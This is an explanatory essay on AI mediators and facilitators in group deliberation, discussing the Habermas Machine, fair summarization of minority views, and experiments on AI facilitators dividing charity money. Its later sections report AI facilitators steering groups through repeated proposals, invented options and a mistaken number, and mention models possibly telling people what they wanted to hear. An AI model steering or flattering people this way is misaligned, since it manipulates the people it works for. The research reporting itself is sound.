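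Some of the possible defenses could hurt honest dissenters. Evron and Schneier mention software that gives less weight to repeated content, takes account of speakers' roles, or favors consensus over strongly expressed views. Helen might repeat her objection because nobody has answered it, and as a dissenter she is outside the consensus. It would be safer to let all three members correct the draft minutes before the board sees them, though this works only if they read the minutes carefully.

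### How much space a minority view should get

Whether a summary treats a minority fairly depends on how fairness is defined. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which evaluates news summaries, distinguishes ratio fairness from equal fairness. If two articles lean left, one is centrist and one leans right, ratio fairness gives those perspectives 50%, 25% and 25% of the summary, while equal fairness gives each a third.

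Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, argue that a summary should represent opinions in proportion to how common they are. They describe a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. If software selects mostly satisfied reviews, every sentence in its summary can be accurate and the summary can still omit the noise. Their method selects reviews whose mix of opinions matches the whole collection. When five AI judges assessed whether answers reflected how common each view was, this method scored 8 percentage points higher than one that looked only for varied opinions. When the judges assessed only whether every view was mentioned, the two methods did about equally well.

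A proportional summary works well for a reader who wants to know what people think, such as a hotel guest or a government reading responses to a consultation. It works much less well for a committee. In a hidden profile, only one member knows each fact that would change the decision, and a proportional summary gives those facts the least space, even though a fact such as the chimney exclusion in B's guarantee is equally true however many members noticed it.

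A rule that every distinct view be mentioned would protect Helen. But in a large consultation, someone has to decide which views are distinct, and there may be more of them than a short report can hold. The rule would also reward people for submitting many slight variations on one opinion. A mediator can instead select actual contributions rather than paraphrase them, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses rules that guarantee a place to every sufficiently large group with a shared view, though not to a lone objector.

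A summarizer could instead give the most space to the reasons that matter most to the decision, which would favor Helen's objection over Ruth's second mention of the price. But a mediator that judges the strength of arguments is doing much more than process intervention, and if it wrongly dismisses an objection, the board may never find out.

These standards conflict less if a summary states how many people hold each view instead of showing it by how much space each view gets. The minutes could read, "Ruth and Omar favor B because it is cheaper and can start in May. Helen will not agree until B's guarantee covers leaks around the chimney, where the roof leaks now." The board would learn both that Helen is outnumbered and why she might be right. With thousands of contributions, a report could give the share of people who hold each common position and list each distinct objection, however few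 people raised it.

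## Drafting a statement the group can accept

Minutes can record that Ruth, Omar and Helen disagree. A group statement is harder to write because it should express what all three can accept. They might all accept "We recommend B if its guarantee covers leaks around the chimney." They might also accept "We recommend B, subject to a suitable guarantee," but Helen may discover later that Ruth thinks the existing guarantee is suitable.

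Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built and tested the best-known AI mediator for this task, the Habermas Machine (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his theory of how people reach understanding through free and reasoned discussion. It works as a caucus mediator, hearing from each member privately and then proposing a statement that all of them might accept. The members never talk to one another.

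### From private opinions to a revised statement

The Habermas Machine combines two language models. One writes statements, and the other predicts how much each member will like them. Both are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 model that newer ones have long surpassed. A group, usually of five people, spends about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion, typically a position and some reasons for it. The average length is 65 words.
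2. The writing model reads all the opinions and produces 16 candidate statements.
3. The predicting model takes one member's opinion at a time and estimates how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software treats the estimated rankings as votes, holds an election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several winning statements.
5. The members read these statements and rank them. A real election, with the same voting rule, selects one.
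6. Each member privately writes a critique of the selected statement.
7. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first statement. The members rank the new ones, and then say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The simulated election spares members from reading dozens of drafts, and it seems to be the most important part of the system. When the researchers removed components one at a time, they found that it did the most to raise approval, according to their later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

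### Two elections

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. If one candidate beats each of the others, it wins.

Suppose five residents of the housing cooperative are debating whether to lift a ban on dogs. Statement A would lift the ban, B would lift it for a one-year trial, and C would keep it. Two residents rank the statements A, B, C. Two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. In a second group, four residents rank them A, B, C and one ranks them C, B, A.

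| Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 3–2 | A wins 4–1 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 | A wins 4–1 |
| B against C | B wins 3–2 | B wins 4–1 |
| Winner | B | A |

In the first group, only one resident ranks B first, so a count of first choices would put it last. The Schulze method selects B because a majority prefers it to each alternative. The method can therefore find a compromise that is the first choice of few people. But the result depends on accurate predictions. If the model wrongly predicted that the fifth resident prefers A to B, A would beat both alternatives 3–2 and be selected instead.

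In the second group, A wins even though the dissenter likes it least. All five residents rank the trial second, so it might have been easier for everyone to accept, but nothing in the method favors it. The voting rule alone does not protect a lone dissenter, so any protection has to come from the critiques or from the wording of the candidates, for example if A includes rules about noise.

Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Among seven people, A might beat B by 5–2 and B might beat C by 5–2, while C beats A by 4–3. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, and C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4, so A wins.

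The researchers chose this method partly because it handles nearly identical statements well. A language model asked for 16 statements may write the same compromise several times in slightly different words. If the software counted only first choices, supporters of that compromise could split their votes among its versions and let a less popular statement win.

### The 2022 predecessor

In an earlier version of the system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) also had Chinchilla write 16 candidates. Instead of holding an election, they predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate and combined these scores with a formula called a social welfare function. Their main version chose the candidate with the highest average score. They also tried choosing the candidate that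 scored highest with its least satisfied member.

These rules can produce different winners. If a first choice in the second group of residents is worth two points, a second choice one and a last choice none, A has the highest average, at 1.6 points against 1.0 for B. But the dissenter gets no points from A, while everyone gets one point from B, so B would win under the other rule. In the experiment, however, the choice of rule did not reliably change average agreement or the agreement of the most dissenting member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the statements with the highest averages already took minority views into account.

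Groups preferred the 2022 system's statements more than 70% of the time to those from a Chinchilla model that had only received instructions or a few examples. Participants also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member 65% of the time, although members hadn't written those opinions to win agreement.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the views of the people in the group or just sounded sensible. They secretly left one or two of the five members' opinions out of the input. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statements less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same.

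Tessler, Evans and colleagues prefer rankings to scores because adding up scores assumes that one person's "strongly agree" means the same as another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike something.

### What the experiments found

The research on the Habermas Machine involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, including 2,473 who supplied training data. Everyone took part in 2023. The questions were about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

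| Experiment | Participants | What differed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 people, 75 groups | One member wrote a competing statement | Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time |
| Full procedure, three rounds of recruitment | 1,692 people, 349 groups | Nothing, or parts of the AI system removed | Agreement rose by about 8 points |
| Critiques withheld | 245 people, 50 groups | Some revised statements ignored the critiques | Groups preferred statements that used them |
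| No mediation | 372 people, 75 groups | Members rated one another's opinions | Agreement did not change |
| Representative sample | 200 people | Recruitment matched the UK population | Agreement rose, as in the full procedure |

The human mediators were participants, not professionals. The researchers randomly chose one person in each group of six, trained them to write group statements, and promised a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. The bonuses could raise a mediator's base pay by about half. The human mediators took several minutes to write each statement, while the AI took seconds. Neither could revise a statement after hearing critiques.

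Participants preferred the AI's statements 56% to 44%, a modest lead over well-motivated amateurs. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the amateurs' 105, and people tended to like longer statements. Participants still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to compare the statements. The outsiders found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. This last result gives some support to the paper's claim that the AI was less biased. But the outsiders saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

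The researchers asked people before and after the procedure whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high." They measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on the two sides. A group split four to one scores 60 (80% minus 20%), and a unanimous group scores 100. When one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40, so an average gain of 8 points is equivalent to one person making that move in one of every five discussions. In the first round of recruitment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

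Groups without mediation read and rated one another's opinions, and their agreement did not change, so seeing others' opinions alone does not seem to explain the gain. However, these groups also wrote no critiques and saw no revised statements, so mediation was not the only difference. Because they never had a conversation either, the experiment can't show whether the Habermas Machine reduces division more than five people talking to one another would.

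The gain doesn't seem to depend on having an AI, either. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence when a group had preferred the human mediator's statement. That experiment had no critiques, which suggests a well-written common statement can bring people closer without a second round.

The 200 people in the representative sample met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether different groups changed their views in the same direction. On some questions they did. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony, though official citizens' assemblies usually provide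 it.

### How much weight the minority received

Tessler and colleagues tested whether group statements gave the majority more weight than its share of the group. They used a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they fed it one sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two results. They could then place any opinion or group statement along that line.

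Suppose four residents want to lift the ban on dogs and their opinions are all at 0 on such a line, while the fifth resident's opinion is at 1. A group statement at 0.2 would give the dissenter one fifth of the weight, in proportion to their share of the group. A statement at 0 would ignore the dissenter, and one at 0.5 would give them as much weight as the other four combined. Real opinions are more scattered, so the researchers used regression to estimate the average weight of minority opinions over many groups.

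Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. The researchers think the weight rose because the first statement leans toward the majority, so minority members have more to object to, and the system then revises the statement to meet their objections. In the three rounds of recruitment, members chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

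The extra weight may be small, because the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.42, and a weight of 0.30 would be almost proportional. The figure is also an average over groups with minorities of different sizes, so it doesn't show how a lone dissenter fares.

A bigger problem is that the line shows how far a statement leans toward yes or no, but not which reasons it contains. If the roof committee used the system, "We cautiously support B" might fall exactly where Helen's share of the group would put it and never mention the chimney. The line is also an imprecise measure of leaning, since where an opinion fell on it explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed with the position.

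Giving minority views extra weight in the statement also did not make them more popular. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A dissenter may therefore see more of their view in the statement and still lose allies. Perhaps people find it easier to accept the majority's position once the statement acknowledges their objections. That would be a benefit if the objections led to real concessions, but not if the statement only mentioned them to be polite.

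Members who are fairly happy with the first draft also have a reason to pretend otherwise if their critiques pull the revised statement toward their own views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input and that people who use it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it.

### Whether vague statements win approval

One way to get everyone's approval is to write a statement that each person can interpret differently. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested whether this works, using statements from the Habermas Machine experiments. Bakker worked on both studies.

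They defined a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. Suppose the residents agree that "well-behaved dogs are welcome," and one dog barks whenever its owner is at work. The statement's ambiguity score for that case is 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people asked who say it allows the dog. If half say it does and half say it doesn't, the score is 1, the maximum. If nine in ten give the same answer, the score is 0.36. A statement's overall score is its average over many cases.

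Recruiting people to judge thousands of cases would have been very expensive, so the researchers used GPT-5 to generate fictional cases and raters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate the raters' judgments. They scored about 70 statements on each of eight topics and looked at groups whose members had started on opposite sides.

As statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. The researchers also examined four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements. There, ambiguous statements were no more likely than clearer ones to win support from both main camps.

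This is reassuring, but the evidence is indirect. In a test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated raters' scores correlated at only 0.48 with those of real people, and the researchers did not check the simulation against people on the Habermas Machine's topics. They also did not adjust for other features of the statements, such as length. And they could compare only statements that the system had already selected for predicted approval, which may have differed little in how vague they were.

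A group's threshold for approval also affects whether vague wording passes. Bakker and colleagues counted a statement as having unanimous support if every member at least somewhat agreed with it, and 41% of discussions of divisive questions produced one. A statement can still meet that standard when vague wording reduces members' agreement from strong to slight. The roof committee could avoid the problem by testing its draft on a specific case before anyone votes. If Helen assumes "a suitable guarantee" includes the chimney and Ruth says it doesn't, they haven't yet agreed on the guarantee.

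Vagueness may be a greater danger in large groups, where fewer specific proposals suit everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that maximizing approval among thousands of people might produce short, bland statements.

### Agreement without better judgment

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If all three members of the roof committee wrongly believe that B is insured, the machine may write a clear and popular statement that repeats the mistake. Its developers acknowledge this and note that other democratic processes have the same weakness.

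The Habermas Machine experiments can't show whether the system improves a group's judgment, because questions such as whether to lower the voting age have no agreed right answer. A hidden profile task would be a useful test. The system might do poorly on one, because it begins by asking members for their opinions, and groups that exchange preferences before facts rarely solve such tasks. Members don't see one another's opinions, which may reduce this risk, but each has already taken a position before reading a statement that might contain a new fact.

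The convergence was probably not just compliance, since people reported their views privately. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's after 30% of discussions and had not changed after 60%. But people can sincerely converge on a mistake, for example if the AI's statements lean toward one side and pull them along. The researchers checked for this and found no significant relationship between how often a group's statements leaned toward a position and how many members moved toward it.

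### The dispute over consensus as a goal

Several critics argue that the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), points out that Habermas did not think a good discussion must end in agreement. Habermas thought that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position. They may still disagree, and any decision they reach should remain open to challenge. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), raises related concerns about the nature of AI-produced agreement and about people's autonomy. Zaghouani, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), summarizes Volpe's argument as a concern that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the freedom that makes a discussion worth having.

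Palomo Hernández also objects that the design doesn't allow a discussion to end with people finding that their positions are irreconcilable. The voting method supports this objection, because an election among 16 statements always produces a winner, even if every member dislikes all 16. Low approval ratings would reveal the failure, but only if the organizers published them with the statement.

The Habermas Machine selects a statement by election, whereas its 2022 predecessor selected the one with the highest average predicted agreement. Palomo Hernández's article is therefore less convincing when it criticizes the system's idea of fairness as utilitarian, because that criticism relies on the predecessor's method.

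A separate complaint is that members never deal with one another directly. Each member writes twice and evaluates twice, always alone, so they can't question one another's reasons and don't have to defend a claim to someone who doubts it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra (2024) argues that isolated people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. On this view, people learn what their opponents value and come to respect them through the friction that the system avoids. Sætra notes that the experiments did not measure whether members trusted or respected one another more afterward. The machine might have found wording that everyone could accept without changing how they felt about each other.

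Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to politics in general. According to Zaghouani, they argue that treating political problems as technical removes the political conflict from them and bypasses the organizations that normally connect citizens with government.

Some of the system's developers responded to such concerns in a paper first presented in April 2025 and published in January 2026. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which may be less than they deeply believe. They say common ground could take the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y," and so set the agenda for a later debate or vote. They describe the AI's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject, and say the AI should not force people's opinions to converge.

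This answers part of the criticism. "We all want the roof fixed by June, but disagree about whether B's guarantee is good enough" would be a useful statement for the roof committee, and the method allows the AI to write it. But the developers trained the system to produce statements that people would approve of, and measured approval by asking, "Do you personally agree with this statement?" That question doesn't distinguish an honest account of a disagreement from a compromise. If members preferred a statement that glossed over their dispute, the system would learn to write more statements like it.

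They concede, citing Sætra, that people who never meet may not develop trust, empathy or reciprocity. They also see advantages in keeping people apart. People may be more honest when nobody in the group can judge them, and in surveys after the experiments participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They think further experiments should test whether personal contact is necessary for a good proposal, or for people to stand by it later.

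The answer probably depends on what the group needs. Five strangers commenting on national policy lose little if they never meet again, but Ruth, Omar and Helen will have to deal with the contractor and one another for months. If Helen gives way because of a well-worded paragraph, without hearing Ruth explain why the price matters so much, the argument may start again with the first leak. However, Ruth's brother works for B, so a private critique may be the only way for Helen to say what she thinks of the firm.

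### Replications and successors

The developers repeated their main findings with several sets of participants and registered their main analyses in advance. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the comparison with human mediators or of the rise in agreement. Much of the data is public, so others can reanalyze it, as Dong and colleagues did. New experiments would be more informative, and could use current models, professional mediators, and a control group whose members talk to each other.

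It is also unclear whether a current model would need the special training. In 2024, the developers found that their small Chinchilla models seemed to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that had received only instructions. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of how well a current one would do with instructions alone.

For larger groups, Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose working in layers, though nobody has yet shown how well this works. A thousand residents could form 100 online tables of ten, each producing a statement. The system would look for common ground among the statements of ten tables at a time, and then among the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be much easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. But if one person at each table held the same objection and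 every table's statement left it out, an objection shared by 100 people would be lost before the second level.

*Habermolt*, a 2026 project, points out that AI makes the mediator faster, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would let more people take part, but it would also move the system even further from the direct exchange that the critics want to preserve.

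Zaghouani instead proposes a design that gives members more control over the text. Every draft would include a line naming the remaining conflicts, and would link each clause to the contributions behind it. Members could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and people would have the final say, including the power to veto the statement. To check whether a contribution had influenced a clause, the system would rewrite the clause without it. If "subject to a suitable guarantee" came out the same without Helen's opinion, she would know that it was not a response to her objection. Zaghouani has not tested the design with real groups.

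## How facilitators influence what a group chooses

A facilitator can change a decision even if it never drafts a statement. Suppose the roof committee has settled on contractor B and must decide how much of the payment to hold back until the roof has been through a winter. Ruth suggests 5%. Helen wants "a lot more than that," and Omar has no strong view. The mediator writes, "So far we have a proposal of 5%. Could everyone accept that, or something slightly higher?"

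The message contains no new fact or argument, but it could influence the result in several ways. It repeats Ruth's proposal and leaves out Helen's, which had no number. It gives the others 5% as a starting point, and people tend to adjust too little from a starting figure, which psychologists call anchoring. It also determines what the committee discusses next. If the mediator had asked what it would cost to repair a leak, the committee might have started from a much larger number. Reading the message also takes time that Helen could have used to explain herself.

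If such messages shift what groups choose, and the groups did not ask for this, the mediator is steering them. Human facilitators can steer groups too. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) found that moderators of a real group decision significantly influenced participants by expressing views in a limited way. But Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators had an effect when Tanzanian voters discussed how to use natural gas revenue. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial in which opinions shifted similarly whether people met with a human moderator, in person or by video, or used Stanford's automated platform.

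### Dividing money among charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tested whether AI facilitators change how groups divide real money (*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 2026). In two experiments in November 2025, 879 participants (a few took part twice) met online in groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities.

Each group had three rounds, and each round covered three of the charities. Each member privately split a budget between the charities, discussed it with the group by text for five minutes, and then privately split it again. The more closely a group's final splits matched, the more weight they had in the actual donations, so members had a reason to agree.

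The first experiment, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people in 225 groups, compared no facilitation with two facilitation strategies, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One facilitator mainly summarized, while the other looked for problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and usually responded with a question. Both were instructed not to introduce their own ideas. Each group had one round in each condition, in random order.

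| Second experiment, average per round | No facilitator | Summarizing | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0 to 100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Turns taken by members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words written by members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the facilitator | – | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality of members' turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
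| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement. The paper describes the effects as consistently positive, but the average gain with the questioning facilitator was the same as with none, about 7 points. Agreement also had little room to improve. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in essentially perfect agreement, and all members had the same information about the charities. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a facilitator could help a group with a serious conflict.

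### Feeling included without speaking more

The facilitators did not make participation more equal either. The paper measures inequality as the variance in the number of turns the three members took, and the differences between conditions are well within the margin of error. Here too, the facilitators had little to correct, because a variance of 2.22 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 turns, when the average member took five. By comparison, the roof committee's eight, five and two turns have a variance of at least 6.

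The facilitators took up much of the discussion. The summarizing facilitator wrote 59% of all the words in its rounds. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote 85%, an average of 579 words in five minutes. At a typical reading speed, members would have needed about half of the discussion time to read them. Claude Haiku wrote the least of the three models, and members took the most turns in its rounds but liked it least.

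Participants in the second experiment significantly preferred facilitated discussion, according to the paper, but how strongly is unclear. Two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so people choosing a favorite round at random would have picked a facilitated one two thirds of the time. Among the reasons people gave for preferring no facilitator, the researchers counted 239 mentions of how much the group already agreed. If each mention came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred no facilitator. People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer no facilitator.

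People who preferred a facilitator often said it made the discussion more inclusive. The researchers counted 196 such comments across the two strategies, compared with 141 about the structure the summarizing facilitator provided and 134 about the useful questions the other facilitator asked. They call this an "illusion of inclusion" because participation had not become more equal.

People might feel included without speaking more. A count of turns includes Helen's message but doesn't show whether anyone responded to it. If a facilitator thanks her by name and repeats her point, she knows it was noticed. Ruth and Omar see this too, and may think the process is fairer even if Helen would have spoken anyway. The improvement is real if people value acknowledgment for its own sake, but illusory if Helen concludes that her point influenced the others when they ignored it. Neither the number of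 turns nor the survey shows whether that happened.

The survey ratings also give reason to doubt that facilitation made people in general feel more included. The average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. The comments about inclusion came from people explaining why they liked a facilitator, so they don't represent everyone. The paper's abstract also reports greater trust in facilitated discussions, but none of the survey questions listed in the paper is about trust. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, by contrast, more members shared facts with facilitation, but they did not feel more able to contribute.

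### How strong the evidence of steering is

The study's main evidence of steering came from donations to the Global Fund for Women. Groups with the questioning facilitator gave it 5.5 percentage points less than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summarizing facilitator gave it 3.8 points less (p < 0.001).

The effect on actual donations was small. Each group considered this charity in only one of its three rounds, and about a third of those rounds had no facilitator. By a rough calculation, the shifts cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 the second experiment distributed. A similar shift in a city's budget could matter much more.

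This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers did not design the experiment to test it. With nine charities and two facilitators, they could make 18 comparisons, and about one would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. A p-value below 0.001 remains significant after correcting for 18 comparisons.

A bigger concern is that there were few independent decisions. Only about 75 groups considered the charity in each condition, and members of the same group usually ended with very similar splits, so three members provide little more evidence than one. If the statistical test treated members as independent, correcting for this could raise a p-value just below 0.001 to about 0.06. The comparison also used only the final splits, so some of the difference may have existed before the discussions began. Comparing how much groups changed their splits during discussion would be more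 informative.

The paper also reports that Gemini increased donations to an animal welfare charity in the first experiment. That experiment had no unfacilitated groups, so the comparison relies on groups from the second experiment, which makes it weaker. The results are a good reason to look for steering in other experiments, but they do not establish how large or common it is.

### Repeated numbers and leading questions

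Parisi and colleagues think facilitators steered groups mainly by repeating members' proposals, which made unusual numbers seem more prominent and legitimate. A transcript from their first experiment shows how this could work. Three members were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One had given 40% to each animal charity and 20% to the orphans. Another had given 50% to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but was willing to change.

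Gemini mentioned the 40/40/20 split once but stated the 50/50/0 split eight times in less than 90 seconds, asking each member in turn whether they were comfortable with it. It offered an alternative but called it a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. All three members accepted 50/50/0, and Gemini declared a consensus with more than two minutes left. They might have chosen the same split without Gemini, since they all preferred the animal charities and the first member had offered to move to 50% after Gemini's first recap.

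In another transcript, GPT-5 mini made a content intervention by suggesting three splits before anyone had proposed one, and a member replied "option b." It then kept averaging members' numbers and asking them to accept the result. Near the end, it mistakenly entered 40% for a member who wanted to give 20% to a rainforest charity, which raised the average it proposed for that charity from about 14% to 21%. The discussion ended four seconds later, before anyone could correct the error.

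These examples show that repeating proposals and inventing options can push a group toward particular numbers, but they don't explain the result for the women's charity. The questioning facilitator produced a larger shift for that charity (5.5 points versus 3.8), even though summarizing facilitators repeat proposals more. The difference may be due to chance, and the questioning facilitator sometimes repeated proposals too. But its questions could also have had an effect. The problem it detected most often was agreement without good reasons, and a group that has to justify its choice may favor charities whose work is easy to describe. In one unfacilitated discussion, a member objected that the women's charity was "too vague" and asked what it would do with the money. A facilitator that asks for reasons might bring out such doubts more often, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

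Questions can also use up the time a group needs to decide. In one round, all three members initially gave the women's charity the largest share, between 40% and 60%. The questioning facilitator asked what had influenced their choices, whether anyone wanted to build on another person's idea, and how they felt about a suggestion to prioritize women and the forest. The group was still discussing priorities when time ran out and never agreed on a number.

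### Influence on words and attention

An AI can affect how people talk even after they stop using it. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomized experiments on this. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer customers' complaints. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to suggest warm, empathetic replies for some participants and formal replies for others. Participants then discussed the work with someone who did not know which version they had used.

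People might repeat words from the task whatever the AI wrote, so Riedl and colleagues compared how many words each person shared with their own AI's messages and with messages the other version of the AI had written for someone else. People shared an average of 3.00 words per utterance with their own AI's messages and 2.79 with the other messages. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about one extra word in every five utterances.

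The second experiment was closer to a facilitated meeting. Twenty teams, with 69 people in total, spent 40 minutes on a puzzle while an assistant introduced as an AI spoke at fixed times. The assistant was actually a set of recorded messages, with either a human or a robotic voice and either useful or useless hints. After it mentioned part of the puzzle, teams talked about that part more. They also used the assistant's term for that part more often, by 6 percentage points on average and by 15 when the assistant sounded human and gave useful hints.

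Teams did this even though they generally did not trust the assistant, and 77% of participants did not see it as a team member. When its hints were useless, teams mostly resisted its names for the central parts of the puzzle but still used its names for minor ones. Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that written instructions would probably have similar effects. People can also be expected to discuss a hint they have just heard. But a facilitator has the same opportunity to direct attention. If it keeps calling Helen's objection "the paperwork issue," the committee may talk about forms and forget the leak.

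AI members may influence a group's language more when there are several of them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants repeatedly paired up to describe an abstract shape. When a third of the participants were AIs using Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the AIs contributed 60.7% of the words in the group's final descriptions. People and AIs agreed less when the researchers told the AIs to stick more firmly to their own wording, but the AIs had more influence over the ideas behind the descriptions. The AIs mostly adapted to people when only one participant in eight was an AI, which is closer to a group with a single mediator, and agreement was slightly stronger than without AIs.

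### Comparing AI influence with deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging whether an AI changes people's views for the better by comparing its effect with that of a deliberative poll. Organizers of such a poll survey a representative sample of citizens before and after they read balanced information, discuss it in small groups and question experts with competing views. This comparison doesn't require deciding which opinions are right, because people who disagree about a policy may still accept deliberative polling as a fair way to change minds.

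The researchers had 4,088 people in the United States each talk privately with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest discussed travel. The policy discussions covered 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and the others were about subjects such as taxes and climate policy.

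About 44% of the people who discussed policy with an AI said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the other political questions (p = 0.02), but not among people who discussed travel. The six models influenced people in similar ways.

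Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the gap did not change significantly after the AI conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that nobody in a private chat has to answer a person who disagrees.

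*DeliberationBench*'s one-to-one format also limits what it can show about facilitators. In a group, a facilitator can influence one member indirectly by prompting another, or by making a proposal seem more popular than it is. An AI might therefore do well in one-to-one conversations and still steer meetings.

Even in private conversations, a positive correlation across 65 proposals does not rule out steering on some of them. It also does not show whether the AI moved people by the right amount, since doubling every shift would leave the correlation unchanged. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the same three researchers, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, warn that an AI could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning sign, but do not recommend that developers train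 models to maximize the correlation.

### When influence is legitimate

Suppose the mediator asks Helen what contractor B's guarantee covers, and she explains that it excludes the chimney. Ruth and Omar check the guarantee and switch to A. The mediator changed the decision by bringing out a relevant fact that they could weigh for themselves. If they had switched because the mediator kept asking whether everyone was comfortable with A, they would have had no better reason to choose A than before.

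How the influence works therefore matters more than how large it is. Hewitt and colleagues consider deliberation legitimate largely because people change their minds for reasons they endorse. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes influence that does not meet this standard. People changed their attitudes more when they saw an AI in the same position as themselves accept an argument than when it remained unpersuaded. A mediator could exploit this by having several AI participants agree with a proposal, without giving the group any new reason to accept it.

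A mediator can influence a group illegitimately even when everything it writes is true. It could steer the roof committee toward A by asking only about B's weaknesses, or by leaving A's weaknesses out of its summaries. Someone who saw only the resulting discussion might think the facts had persuaded the group. To judge whether the mediator had been fair, they would also need to know what it had chosen not to ask.

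One objection is that groups have no neutral starting point for a mediator to steer them away from. In one of the unfacilitated charity discussions, a member proposed a 50/30/20 split, and the other two accepted it within half a minute. People anchor one another, and confident members often decide what the group talks about. The unfacilitated groups may have given the women's charity too much because someone mentioned it first. If so, the facilitators may have corrected a bias. The experiment can't show which groups made the better choice.

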